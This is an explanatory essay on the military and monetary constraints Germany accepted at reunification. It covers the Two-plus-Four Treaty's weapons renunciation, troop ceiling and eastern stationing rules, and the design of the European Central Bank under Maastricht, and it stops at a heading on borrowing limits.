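# Germany's acceptance of military and monetary constraints at reunification

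## Germany and its neighbours before the settlement

On 3 October 1990 the German Democratic Republic (East Germany) became part of the Federal Republic of Germany (West Germany). The united country gained full sovereignty, which neither German state had enjoyed since the Second World War, but it also accepted constraints. In the Two-plus-Four Treaty, which the two German states signed with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France on 12 September 1990, Germany agreed to cap its armed forces and to remain without nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In the Maastricht Treaty, which the members of the European Community signed in February 1992, it agreed to give up the Deutsche Mark for a common European currency. Scholars disagree about why Germany accepted these constraints. Some argue that wary neighbours demanded them in return for reunification, some that Germany chose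 them to reassure its neighbours, and others that they were concessions in which Germany gave up little. Which explanation is right depends largely on what the neighbours could have withheld in 1989 and on the limits that West Germany already lived under.

### What the Four Powers could still decide

The division of Germany began with its defeat in 1945. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France (the Four Powers) each occupied a zone, and on 5 June 1945 they jointly assumed "supreme authority with respect to Germany", while stating that they were not annexing it. They also split Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone, into four sectors. Relations between Moscow and the Western powers broke down before they had concluded a peace treaty with Germany. In 1949 the three western zones became the Federal Republic, with its capital in Bonn, and the Soviet zone became the German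 Democratic Republic. East Germany walled off West Berlin in August 1961.

Both German states became sovereign in 1955, but the four occupying powers reserved some of their rights. CVCE's *Convention on relations between the Three Powers and the FRG* (1954), from an online archive of European integration, records the Western terms. The three Western powers ended their occupation and recognised West Germany's "full authority of a sovereign State", but under Article 2 they kept their rights "relating to Berlin and to Germany as a whole", including reunification and a peace settlement. West Germany could do little to contest those rights. The three powers had to consult it, but Article 9 barred every court, including the arbitration tribunal the convention created, from hearing disputes about the rights. The Soviet Union made a similar reservation in its 1955 treaty with East Germany. In German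 History in Documents and Images' *Quadripartite Agreement on Berlin* (1971), which settled practical arrangements for the city, the four powers agreed that their rights and responsibilities "remain unchanged".

Under German law, East Germany could join the Federal Republic without the consent of any foreign government. Article 23 of the Basic Law, West Germany's constitution, allowed other parts of Germany to join, and the Saar had used it in 1956. But as Frowein (1992) explains in *The Reunification of Germany*, the Four Powers had never revoked their 1945 declaration, so ending their rights required a treaty with all of them. Without one, four foreign governments would have kept authority over a united Germany's capital, and the country's eastern border would have remained unsettled. At Potsdam in 1945, the Allies had put the land east of the rivers Oder and Neisse under Polish administration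 and left the final frontier to a peace settlement. As late as 1990, the CIA noted in its *World Factbook* entries for both German states that the US government did not consider Germany's final borders to have been established.

Frowein thinks none of the four powers could lawfully have refused. The Western powers had committed themselves in Article 7 of the 1954 convention to work for a reunified Germany with a liberal-democratic constitution, integrated within the European community. He argues that once East Germans had voted freely for unity, a Soviet attempt to block it would have been intervention in Germany's internal affairs. This is a strong argument against an outright veto but a weaker one against delay, since nobody had set a date by which the four must agree to a settlement. Delay would have hurt Bonn because skilled workers were leaving East Germany. The CIA counted hundreds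 of thousands of them, enough to bring East Germany's growth to a standstill by the end of 1989.

Soviet diplomats thought the Four Power rights were useful. *Rights, Responsibilities and Approaches of the USSR in German Affairs* (Kochemasov, 2019), a memorandum that the Soviet ambassador in East Berlin wrote in early 1990, advised Moscow to drop its long-held position that East Berlin was part of East Germany. If Moscow adopted the Western view that all of Berlin had a special status under the Four Powers, East Germany could not bring the city with it when it joined the Federal Republic. Berlin would become "a sort of a regulator" of the merger. Soviet troops in the city would also have a different legal status from those in the rest of East Germany, so a deal to withdraw the others would not remove them. The ambassador worried that the two states might unite before the talks had finished,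 leaving the four powers to work out what rights they still held. An ambassador's memorandum is not government policy, but this one is a fair guide to how much obstruction the law allowed.

The Soviet Union had about 380,000 troops in East Germany, according to the Wilson Center's *The East German Election and Soviet Troop Withdrawals*, a declassified American analysis written before the March 1990 election. The Federation of American Scientists' *The European Context* gives a slightly lower figure, 363,700. No German government could have expelled these troops, so their departure required Soviet agreement. The American analysts expected that a sharp reduction in their number would itself do much to advance unification.

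The newspaper Stars and Stripes (1990) put the American presence in West Germany at about 250,000. A British minister told Parliament in December 1989 that Britain had 55,200 soldiers in its Army of the Rhine, 12,182 air force personnel and a little under 3,000 troops in Berlin (Hansard, 1989). France also kept a force in West Germany. Unlike the Soviet troops, these forces were ones Bonn wanted as protection. They still gave Western governments a say, because if Germany lost its allies' goodwill, it risked losing their garrisons while the Soviet army was still in the country.

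### Limits already in force

West Germany was used to military limits by 1989. It had accepted the main ones in October 1954 as the condition for having an army, two months after the French parliament rejected a plan for a common European army. Its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised that the country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The undertaking, as worded in German History in Documents and Images' *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), does not cover possession or production abroad. Adenauer also accepted supervision by the Western European Union, a defence organisation whose other members were Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

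A second list covered long-range missiles, warships above 3,000 tons, submarines above 350 tons and strategic bombers. The Western European Union could amend this list by a two-thirds vote if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander in Europe recommended it. It had done so four times by May 1961, the minister Edward Heath told the British Parliament (Hansard, 1961). The ban on making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had no such procedure.

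The 1954 agreements also limited the size of forces. In the UK Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955), the member states accepted maximum sizes for the land and air forces that each would place under NATO command in peacetime. West Germany's limits were twelve divisions and about 1,350 aircraft, with a light coastal navy. Any increase needed the unanimous approval of the other members, and NATO's supreme commander carried out inspections to check compliance. The burden was partly mutual, since France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands accepted similar ceilings and Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent, but only West Germany renounced whole classes of weapons. The governments also replaced the 1948 treaty's reference to steps to take if Germany renewed "a policy of aggression" with a phrase about encouraging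 the integration of Europe.

In November 1954 a British member of parliament asked what would stop West Germany from raising extra forces under purely national control. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, pointed to the protocol on force levels and to a NATO resolution (Hansard, 1954). The question never became pressing, because West Germany placed nearly all its forces under NATO command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Germany at the Pivot* (1989) reported that the Bundeswehr, the West German armed forces, had 485,000 active personnel, and that all of them except the Territorial Army, which handled rear-area defence, came under NATO's supreme commander. To fight a war alone, West Germany would first have had to withdraw its army from that command.

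The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed most of the gaps in West Germany's 1954 undertaking on nuclear weapons. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. As a state without nuclear weapons, it promised not to make them or acquire them from anyone else, and it accepted international inspection of its nuclear material. The nuclear weapons that NATO kept on West German soil remained in American custody.

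### The Bundesbank and other people's interest rates

In monetary affairs, by contrast, West Germany's neighbours depended on it. From 1979 most members of the European Community kept their exchange rates within narrow bands under the European Monetary System. The Deutsche Mark was the strongest currency in the system, largely because the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, took no instructions from the government and had a legal duty to protect the currency's value. When the Bundesbank raised its interest rate, money moved into marks and the franc fell towards the bottom of its band, so the French government had to raise French rates or devalue. In effect, France got a monetary policy set for German conditions, regardless of French unemployment. The franc lost ground to the mark in five realignments between 1981 and 1987. French ministers complained that the countries with weak currencies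 did all the adjusting, and that the decisions were made by an institution with no obligations to France. A European central bank would give France a say in those decisions. In April 1989, before German unity was in prospect, a committee under Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, proposed a plan for monetary union that included such a bank.

### Why a larger Germany worried its neighbours

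Germany had invaded most of its neighbours within living memory, and Poland had a current concern as well because its border with Germany was still unsettled. Western Europe had a subtler concern about the balance between its largest states. West Germany, France, Britain and Italy were close enough in population to count as equals, and each had ten votes in the Community's Council of Ministers. Reunification would end this rough parity in population.

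| | Population, 1990 (millions) | Output, 1989 (US$ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 62.2 | 946 |
| East Germany | 16.3 | 160 |
| The two together | 78.5 | 1,105 |
| France | about 56 | about 820 |
| Britain | about 57 | about 820 |

A united Germany would have some 40 per cent more people than France. West Germany's economy was already larger than France's, and East Germany added less to the gap than the table suggests, because the estimate of its output turned out to be far too high. People at the time did not know that, and they saw the strongest economy in Western Europe about to gain sixteen million people and a central position in a continent whose eastern half was opening up.

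Germany's neighbours also saw its army, which Air & Space Forces Magazine called the largest standing army in Western Europe. The magazine gave it some 5,100 main battle tanks, more than Germany had used against France in 1940. Few people expected a new invasion. The magazine also raised a likelier danger, that Germany would find opportunities in the East and its interests there would conflict with NATO's. The article, published eight days before the Berlin Wall opened, said that few expected early reunification because of the alarm it would cause across Europe. The leaders of Britain, France and the Soviet Union all voiced some of that alarm in the months that followed.

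### The commitment problem

Fears about the future are hard to settle with a promise. Suppose a landlord sells a building to a tenant but wants to keep a shop on the ground floor at the old rent, and the tenant promises not to raise it. The landlord can refuse to sell, but once the sale is made, the promise rests on the buyer's goodwill. Even if the buyer is sincere, the landlord cannot be sure of it, and a sincere buyer may later have a change of heart or sell to someone else. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to trust because the party making it will later be strong enough to break it. It can prevent a sale that would have suited both sides.

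The buyer can help in two ways. One is to do something a grasping buyer would not, such as paying for repairs to the shop before the sale. This shows the landlord what the buyer intends, but only if the repairs would be too expensive for someone who planned to raise the rent. The other is to sign a long lease that a court will enforce, which restrains the buyer and any later owner whatever their intentions. The difference matters most when circumstances change. Good evidence about a buyer's character in one year is a poor guide to whoever owns the building ten years later, while the lease still holds as long as the court enforces it. Many real promises both give evidence of intentions and restrain the people who make them.

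In 1990 Germany wanted its neighbours to agree to reunification. Their leverage, meaning what they could withhold or impose if Germany refused their terms, was greatest before they signed away their rights and before the Soviet army left. Helmut Kohl, the chancellor, could speak for his own intentions but hardly for those of a German government in 2010. Anyone who doubted a later government's intentions had reason to ask for an arrangement with continuing conditions rather than give up their rights outright.

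### From the Wall to Maastricht

Two negotiations overlapped in these years, one on Germany's external status and one on Europe's money. The first opened in Bonn on 5 May 1990 and ended in Moscow on 12 September, as CVCE's *The Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* recounts. The Four Powers suspended the use of their rights without waiting for ratification (*Declaration by the Four Powers suspending the operation of quadripartite rights*, CVCE, 1990). The formal negotiation on monetary union opened more than two months later, but the decision to hold it dates from December 1989, when all those rights were still in force.

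| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 November 1989 | East Germany opens the Berlin Wall. |
| 28 November 1989 | Kohl presents a ten-point plan for German unity to the West German parliament. |
| 8–9 December 1989 | At Strasbourg, Community leaders agree to call an intergovernmental conference on monetary union (the formal negotiation needed to change the Community's treaties) before the end of 1990. |
| 10 February 1990 | In Moscow, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agrees with Kohl that the Germans alone may decide whether to live in one state. |
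| 13 February 1990 | At Ottawa, the Four Powers and the two German states agree to hold six-way talks. |
| 18 March 1990 | East Germany holds free elections; parties in favour of early unification win about 80 per cent of the vote. |
| 5 May 1990 | The Two-plus-Four talks open in Bonn. |
| 1 July 1990 | East Germany adopts the Deutsche Mark. The first stage of European monetary union begins on the same day. |
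| 16 July 1990 | Kohl and Gorbachev agree on the main terms of the settlement. |
| 31 August 1990 | The two German states sign the Unification Treaty. |
| 12 September 1990 | The six governments sign the Two-plus-Four Treaty in Moscow. |
| 1 October 1990 | The Four Powers declare their rights suspended, with effect from 3 October. |
| 3 October 1990 | East Germany joins the Federal Republic. |
| 14 November 1990 | Germany and Poland sign a treaty confirming their border. |
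| 19 November 1990 | NATO and Warsaw Pact states sign the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which limits heavy weapons. |
| 15 December 1990 | The intergovernmental conference on monetary union opens in Rome. |
| 15 March 1991 | The Soviet Union deposits the last ratification; the Two-plus-Four Treaty enters into force and Four Power rights end. |
| 9–10 December 1991 | Community leaders agree on the new treaty at Maastricht. |
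| 7 February 1992 | The member states sign the Maastricht Treaty. |
| 1 November 1993 | The Maastricht Treaty enters into force. |

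## The troop ceiling and the weapons renunciation

The Two-plus-Four Treaty's ten articles and one-sentence minute fill five pages of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (1991). Both German states signed the treaty, but East Germany would cease to exist three weeks later, so Article 8 provided that the united Germany would ratify it and take on its duties.

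Under Article 1 of the treaty, Germany would consist of the Federal Republic, East Germany and the whole of Berlin, would make no territorial claims, and would confirm its border with Poland in a separate treaty. It also had to remove from its constitution anything that conflicted with those borders, including the sentence in Article 23 of the Basic Law that allowed other parts of Germany to join. In Article 2 the two German governments declared that "only peace will emanate from German soil" and that Germany would use its weapons only as its constitution and the United Nations Charter allowed. In *External Security and Military Aspects of German Unification*, Torsten Stein (1991), a law professor and reserve colonel, found that this declaration added nothing to what the Charter and the Basic Law already required. He took the military clauses that follow more seriously.

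### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

In Article 3(1) the two governments "reaffirm their renunciation" of making, possessing and controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and declare that the united Germany will abide by it too. West Germany's 1954 pledge covered only manufacture on its own territory, so for some of these weapons, though not all, the article went beyond reaffirming existing commitments.

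| Weapons | Earlier duty not to make them | Earlier duty not to possess or control them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1954 pledge; Non-Proliferation Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Biological | 1954 pledge; Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Chemical | 1954 pledge | No treaty, only a press statement of 1972 |

Stein accepted that the duties on nuclear and biological weapons were old. West Germany already owed them to the Soviet Union as well as to its Western allies, since Moscow was a party to both treaties. For chemical weapons, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited use in war but not manufacture or possession, and in 1990 there was no wider ban for West Germany to join. In its memorandum to parliament on the Two-plus-Four Treaty, the government cited a press statement it had issued on the day the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.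 In it, the government promised not to develop, acquire or store the chemical agents that West Germany had already promised not to make. Stein judged from the statement's form and wording that it was a political commitment and created no legal duty. If he is right, Article 3(1) was the first legal bar on German possession of chemical weapons. Germany's special position was brief, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, imposed the same ban on every state that joined.

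The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, has gone further than Stein on nuclear weapons. Its *Atomare Bewaffnung Deutschlands und Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (2024) calls the nuclear clause purely declaratory. Under the law of treaties, a treaty binds a state across its whole territory, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have covered the enlarged Federal Republic anyway. But a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty under its Article 10, as North Korea did, whereas the Two-plus-Four Treaty has no exit clause. Repeating the pledge there may therefore have removed Germany's option to withdraw from it. This depends on whether Article 3(1) is an independent promise. The two governments undertook to abide by "these commitments", which could refer only to commitments that existed elsewhere. An earlier paper by the research service, *Rechtliche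 Grenzen einer etwaigen atomaren Bewaffnung Deutschlands*, supports reading it as an independent promise, since it describes Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons in the Two-plus-Four Treaty as binding under international law.

Germany kept its part in NATO's nuclear planning. Under nuclear sharing, German forces maintained aircraft that could deliver American warheads in a war. Stein explained that Article 3(1) left this intact because the warheads remained under foreign control in peacetime, so Germany neither possessed nor controlled them, and because the pledge did not stop German carriers from launching them in wartime once they had been released. When West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it declared that NATO would continue to ensure its security, and in 1990 the government told parliament that this declaration still held for the united Germany. The Two Plus Four Treaty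 bars nuclear weapons and their carriers only from the former East Germany.

### The ceiling and its legal form

In Article 3(2), Germany undertook to reduce its armed forces to 370,000, with no more than 345,000 in the ground and air forces. Kohl and Gorbachev had settled the figure in July. The historian Tim Geiger puts German forces at the time at about 450,000 in the West and 100,000 in the East. Germany therefore had to shed about 180,000 soldiers, a third of the total. Even after disbanding the whole East German army, it would have had to cut the Bundeswehr by another 80,000. Stein called this a true advance concession because no other state had promised to reduce its troop numbers. The CFE Treaty of November 1990 limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, but not soldiers.

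Article 3(2) is unusual in quoting a government statement in full rather than directly stating that Germany shall reduce its forces to 370,000. The West German government made the statement on 30 August 1990 in Vienna, where the NATO and Warsaw Pact states were negotiating the CFE Treaty, and East Germany "expressly associated itself" with it. In Article 3(3) the Four Powers merely "take note" of the German statements, although in Article 7 they "hereby terminate" their own rights. In the quoted statement, Germany undertakes to "reduce" its forces within three to four years, and only the later phrase "this overall ceiling" implies that the limit would still apply after the reduction.

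On 28 September 1990, Senator Joe Biden asked Robert Zoellick, the chief American negotiator, before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee whether Germany's promise to reduce its troops was legally binding. Zoellick called it "a politically binding, not a legally binding statement". *Zur Personalstärke der deutschen Streitkräfte im Lichte des Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrags* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025) quotes the exchange. Other states expect a government to keep a politically binding promise, but breaking one does not violate international law. Zoellick still considered the promise solid, and said that if the CFE Treaty failed, Germany would carry out the reduction anyway and choose another date to begin.

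Three days earlier, President George Bush's *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Treaty on the Reunification of Germany* (1990) had also used soft language, listing the ceiling among the "assurances" that the two German states had given. But the same list also included the renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so the word is poor evidence about legal force.

Stein thought the American view "highly unlikely" to be correct. A state can legally bind itself by a unilateral declaration if it clearly intends to be bound and other states rely on the declaration in good faith. The German government had published the Vienna statement under the heading "binding declaration", which for Stein settled the question of intention. He concluded that quoting the statement in the Two-plus-Four Treaty had not turned it into a treaty duty, because the introductory words, the quotation marks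 and the Four Powers' "take note" all indicated that it was still Germany's own promise.

A state can revoke a unilateral promise more easily than it can leave a treaty, though it must consider those who have relied on the promise. At the end of the Vienna statement, the German government says it assumes that the other states at the talks will also contribute, including by limiting their troops. Stein did not regard that sentence as a condition, but he argued that Germany could lawfully revoke its promise if it ended up as the only state to reduce its forces.

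This argument is weakest on reliance. Stein conceded that the requirement might not yet be met, because no other state had cut its forces in reliance on the German promise. But he looked for reliance only in foreign troop cuts. The Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw more than 360,000 troops from Germany, under an article that mentions the German reduction. That withdrawal is much more tangible than a cut in another country's forces, and if it counts as reliance, the German promise is firmer and harder to revoke than Stein supposed.

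The research service returned to the question in February 2025 and left open whether the promise was legally binding or merely political. Several points favour a political promise. The verb "undertakes" can describe a political commitment, and the German statement was attached to the CFE Treaty but was not part of it. Most of the Two-plus-Four Treaty restates duties that Germany already had, so it is less likely to contain a new one. Zoellick's testimony also supports this interpretation, as does the historical literature on the CFE talks, in which Moscow obtained the limit it wanted but not as a treaty duty. In favour of a binding duty, the research service gives weight to the purpose of the promise. The ceiling was central to the settlement on German unity, and Bonn had negotiated it more with Moscow than in the Vienna arms-control talks.

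In September 1990 the German government used the heading that impressed Stein, but a year later, in the bill to ratify the CFE Treaty, it described the same text as one of three "political declarations" that accompanied the treaty. The drafting is strong evidence against a treaty duty, since negotiators who wanted one could easily have written it. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between Zoellick's view that the promise was political and Stein's view that it was unilateral but legally binding. The distinction had little practical importance at the time because, as the research service notes, nobody seriously doubted that Germany would make the cuts.

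### Suspension of the CFE Treaty

The legal question gained practical importance when Russia left the CFE Treaty on 7 November 2023 and Germany, in coordination with its NATO allies, suspended it with effect from 8 April 2024. The research service argues that suspending a treaty normally also suspends the declarations attached to it, and that this applies to the German statement. If the ceiling was only a political promise, Germany never had a legal duty to keep it. If it was legally binding, the research service thinks the duty has probably lapsed, because Article 3(2) has no content apart from the statement and therefore stops applying when the CFE Treaty does. Any legal duty would revive if Russia changed course and Germany resumed the treaty, which it has suspended but not terminated.

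The research service's argument supports at most a "probably". It relies on the sentence that makes the CFE Treaty's entry into force the starting date for the reduction, and infers that the promise would have become obsolete if that treaty had never come about. Zoellick had told the Senate the opposite. By 2024, the starting date was also more than thirty years in the past, and the later collapse of an arms-control treaty does not obviously end a promise that Germany made to settle its reunification. Still, no court has ruled on the question, and the debate about how large the Bundeswehr should now become is proceeding without a ruling.

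### Who counts towards the ceiling

The Vienna statement limits "the personnel strength of the armed forces" without defining it. The research service concludes that the phrase covers soldiers on active duty (professionals, those on fixed-term contracts and conscripts) but not reservists. The government's 1991 bill described the figures as active strength, and German planning in the following decade assumed the same. A 1994 plan provided for 340,000 active soldiers and roughly as many reservists in wartime, and under the 1995 personnel structure Germany could still have raised 680,000 soldiers at the turn of the century. Both totals are far above the 370,000 ceiling, and the research service treats them as evidence of how Germany understood its promise.

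The exclusion has a limit, because a reservist called up by the Bundeswehr is a soldier until the call-up ends. The Vienna statement has no rule for people who serve for several months. The European states adopted one two years later, when they agreed on troop limits for all of them.

### Limits for the other states

Germany did not want to be the only country in Europe with a cap on its soldiers. When it signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990, it secured two commitments to prevent this. Article XVIII required all parties to continue negotiating, including on personnel limits, and the other states declared that they would not enlarge their ground and air forces during the talks. In its 1991 bill, the German government said that the duty to negotiate served Germany's interest in avoiding a special status (*Sonderstellung*). It presented the result as not discriminating against Germany, because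 the German limits were part of a wider system in which the other states accepted broadly similar obligations.

The follow-up agreement, which diplomats call CFE-1A, came on 10 July 1992 in Helsinki. The *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces*, which FAS reproduces in full, sets a national limit on each state's land-based troops in Europe, excluding most naval personnel.

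| State | Limit on personnel in Europe |
|---|---|
| Russia | 1,450,000 |
| Turkey | 530,000 |
| Ukraine | 450,000 |
| Germany | 345,000 |
| France | 325,000 |
| Italy | 315,000 |
| Spain | 300,000 |
| Britain | 260,000 |
| United States | 250,000 |
| Poland | 234,000 |

Germany's limit was the one it had already promised for its ground and air forces in 1990, and it was higher than any other European Community member's. The limits took effect in March 1996, 40 months after the CFE Treaty entered into force. NTI's copy of the CFE Treaty (1990) dates its entry into force to 9 November 1992. Reservists counted toward the limits if they served full-time for more than 90 consecutive days.

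CFE-1A largely ended Germany's isolation, but some differences remained. Germany's total of 370,000 included the navy, while no other state accepted a limit on its sailors. The other governments could also raise their limits more easily. A state that wanted a higher limit had to notify the rest and explain its reasons, and the new figure took effect after 42 days unless another state objected. An objection could lead to a conference of up to three weeks, but the text does not state what happens if the conference fails to agree. The Vienna statement contains no such procedure. CFE-1A was also explicitly politically binding, while the status of the German promise of 1990 was less certain.

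CFE-1A also affects Stein's argument that Germany could withdraw its promise if it ended up as the only state with a troop limit. From 1992, other states had limits too. But CFE-1A lasts only as long as the CFE Treaty, which is suspended between Russia and the NATO states. The other states' limits therefore no longer have a basis, and Germany could argue that it is again the only state with one. Stein's reasoning would then allow Germany to withdraw the promise, whereas the research service thinks the legal duty has probably lapsed without any withdrawal.

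### The Soviet withdrawal

Article 4 provides that Soviet forces will leave Germany by the end of 1994 "in connection with the implementation of" the German troop reduction, but the two processes ran to different timetables. The German reduction was to begin when the CFE Treaty entered into force, which looked uncertain in early 1991. Moscow had turned three army divisions into naval infantry, which the treaty did not cover, and the American government refused to submit the treaty to the Senate until the matter was resolved. The treaty eventually entered into force in November 1992, which put the German deadline between November 1995 and November 1996, at least ten months after the Soviet withdrawal was due to end.

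Stein saw the wording of Article 4 as a possible basis for Moscow to keep troops in Germany until the Bundeswehr had shrunk. Stein noted, however, that the separate German–Soviet treaty of 12 October 1990, which regulated the withdrawal in detail, sets the same final date without mentioning the ceiling. When the German government explained that treaty to parliament, it cited Article 4 but left out the words that connect the withdrawal to the ceiling. Stein concluded that there was no strict legal link but a clear political one. If Germany had fallen behind, the Soviet Union could have pleaded that circumstances had changed and slowed its own departure. This gave Moscow some leverage over the ceiling for about four years, until its troops had left and it had nothing comparable to withhold.

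### Foreign forces and nuclear weapons in the East

Article 5 sets special rules for the former East Germany in two stages. While Soviet troops remained, Germany could station only territorial defence units there, outside NATO's command structure. American, British and French troops could stay in Berlin at Germany's request but could not grow in number, and no other foreign forces could enter the region. After the Soviet withdrawal, German units assigned to NATO could move in without nuclear weapon carriers. Aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons may be based there if they are equipped only for a conventional role. The last sentence of Article 5(3) permanently bars foreign forces and nuclear weapons, which "will not be stationed in that part of Germany or deployed there".

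A dispute over the word "deployed" nearly delayed the signing. John Weston, a senior British official at the talks, described the last two days in a letter that historians later published as *Two plus Four* (Weston, 2019). The British, Americans and French wanted to ban only deployments for large-scale manoeuvres, so that NATO troops could still hold smaller exercises in the East. The West Germans provisionally agreed with the Soviets on a plain ban on deployment. West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, would explain orally that Germany would interpret "deployed" for itself, and the Soviets would listen in silence. The three allies objected that this would bind NATO indefinitely and restrict Germany more than Kohl had agreed in July. Around midnight, Soviet officials told the delegations that the signing was in doubt. The next day, the American secretary of state, James Baker,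 suggested a written minute for all six ministers to sign, and his Soviet counterpart accepted.

Under this Agreed Minute, the German government decides what "deployed" means, "in a reasonable and responsible way" and taking every party's security interests into account. Stein read this as leaving the decision to Germany, with no duty to consult, though he thought Soviet interests probably ruled out large exercises. Weston was irritated by the affair and wrote partly to complain about the Germans, so his tone should be treated with some caution, but his account shows that Bonn accepted a tighter restriction than its allies wanted.

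The treaty does not define "foreign armed forces" either. *Völkerrechtliche Verpflichtungen aus dem Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024) takes the phrase to mean armed units, essentially combat and combat-support troops, whose distance from the Russian border could affect how threatened Russia feels. On that interpretation, a multinational headquarters with foreign staff officers would not necessarily breach the treaty. Stein added that the whole restriction would cease to apply if Germany were attacked, and probably as soon as an attack seemed imminent in a crisis.

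### Alliances and sovereignty

Article 6 leaves Germany's "right" to belong to alliances untouched. The clause allowed the united country into NATO, which the Soviet Union had at first opposed, and extended the alliance's defence commitment to the former East Germany. But under the NATO treaty any member can leave a year after giving notice, and nothing in the Two-plus-Four Treaty takes that option away from Germany. Stein thought Germany's western neighbours had their own reasons for wanting it inside NATO, since they had never liked the idea of German forces under purely national control, but the six governments did not write that preference into the settlement.

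Article 7 ended the Four Powers' rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole and gave Germany "full sovereignty over its internal and external affairs". The Four Powers had only suspended these rights until the last ratification arrived, so lawyers could ask whether the rights would have revived if the Soviet parliament had refused to ratify. Stein mentioned the problem without solving it. Rights over "Germany as a whole" arguably no longer applied to anything once Germany had united, but Bush had urged the Senate to act quickly so that Germany could achieve its unity "irrevocably", which implies that its unity could still be revoked.

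Sovereignty also changed the terms on which allied troops stayed in Germany. Before 1990, West Germany could not end on its own the 1954 convention that allowed American, British, French and other troops to stay on its territory. An exchange of notes in September 1990 let Germany end the arrangement with any of those states on two years' notice.

### Inspection, penalties and withdrawal

None of the treaty's ten articles provides for inspection. The treaty creates no tribunal, sets no penalty, and does not restore the Four Powers' rights if Germany breaks a promise. Other agreements allowed inspectors to check some German promises. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty covered nuclear material, and CFE-1A used the CFE Treaty's inspections of military sites. Inspectors at a German barracks could ask how many soldiers served there and demand an explanation if the number differed from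 what Germany had reported. But each state remained responsible for its own figures, and the inspections did not cover the navy as a whole, so nobody outside Germany could ever fully verify that it kept to the 370,000 troop ceiling.

The treaty has no withdrawal clause. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Loslösung vom Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (2026), a paper by the parliament's specialists in international law, examines the other routes in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and finds none that a single party could realistically use. The parties could end the treaty together, but their agreement is a remote prospect. An implied right to leave is hard to claim because the governments called the settlement "final" in its title. A serious breach by another party is unlikely to be available as a ground because the others have almost no duties left to breach. Nor can a party cite a fundamental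 change of circumstances to leave a treaty that fixes a border.

Ending the treaty would do little for the Four Powers, because termination releases states from future duties but does not undo what they have already done. Russia could not regain its rights in Berlin or its bases by denouncing the treaty. The continuing duties fall mainly on Germany. The research service lists two, the renunciation of nuclear weapons and the ban on foreign forces in the former East, but does not include the troop ceiling.

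## What Germany gave up and obtained at Maastricht

The Two-plus-Four Treaty limited the size of the Bundeswehr but left it under German command. The Maastricht Treaty went further with the Bundesbank, transferring its main power, the setting of interest rates, to a new European central bank in which Germany had only a small share of the votes. Germany got most of what it wanted in the design of the new bank, but little of the political union that Kohl had hoped would accompany it.

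### An interest-rate decision before and after

Suppose, using invented numbers, that German prices are rising quickly and the Bundesbank judges that an interest rate of 8 per cent would slow them. France has low inflation and high unemployment, so a rate of 5 per cent would suit it better. Before monetary union, under the European Monetary System, the Bundesbank sets its rate at 8 per cent and France must either match that rate or devalue the franc.

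Now suppose both countries belong to a monetary union in which Germany produces a third of the output and the other members need the same rate as France. The common central bank has to keep prices stable across the whole area, so German conditions count for about a third of its decision. A third of the 8 per cent Germany needs plus two thirds of the 5 per cent the others need is 6 per cent, which the bank sets for everyone. The rate is now one point too high for France, instead of three, and two points too low for Germany. German prices therefore rise faster than the Bundesbank would have allowed, and no German institution can raise the rate.

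Central bankers do not follow such a formula. Each member of the new bank's council has one vote on interest rates, and a simple majority decides. If members voted according to conditions at home, Germany would do worse than under the formula, because in the example the other members would outvote the Germans and set 5 per cent. When monetary union began with eleven countries, the council had seventeen members, and the president of the Bundesbank had one vote, the same as the governor of Luxembourg's central bank.

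### A central bank on the German model

The Bank of England's *The Maastricht agreement on economic and monetary union*, published in the month the governments signed the treaty, describes a system of national central banks headed by the European Central Bank (ECB). The governors of the national banks sit on the ECB's council with a full-time executive board. The heads of government appoint the board's members for a single eight-year term. No council member may take instructions from a government or a Community body. The chair of the Community's finance ministers may attend council meetings and submit motions but may not vote.

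The bank's "primary objective" is "to maintain price stability", according to the treaty text on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. The bank must also support the Community's general economic policies, but only where this does not endanger stable prices.

These terms resemble the Bundesbank's but are better protected. The Bundesbank owed its independence to an ordinary German law, which parliament could have changed. To change the ECB's independence, every member state would have to ratify a treaty amendment. In December 1992, Germany also amended Article 88 of the Basic Law so that the Bundesbank's powers could pass only to a European central bank that was independent and gave priority to stable prices.

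Accepting an independent central bank was a large concession for France. Thiemeyer's *Economic Models in France and Germany* describes a French republican tradition that treats economic questions as political ones and expects a democratically controlled administration to guide the markets. A central bank that ministers cannot instruct fits badly with that tradition. Loth's *Negotiating the Maastricht Treaty*, a history based on French presidential and German chancellery files, finds that the French president, François Mitterrand, let his representative on the Delors committee accept an independent bank because he knew he could not get monetary union any other way.

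### Limits on government borrowing

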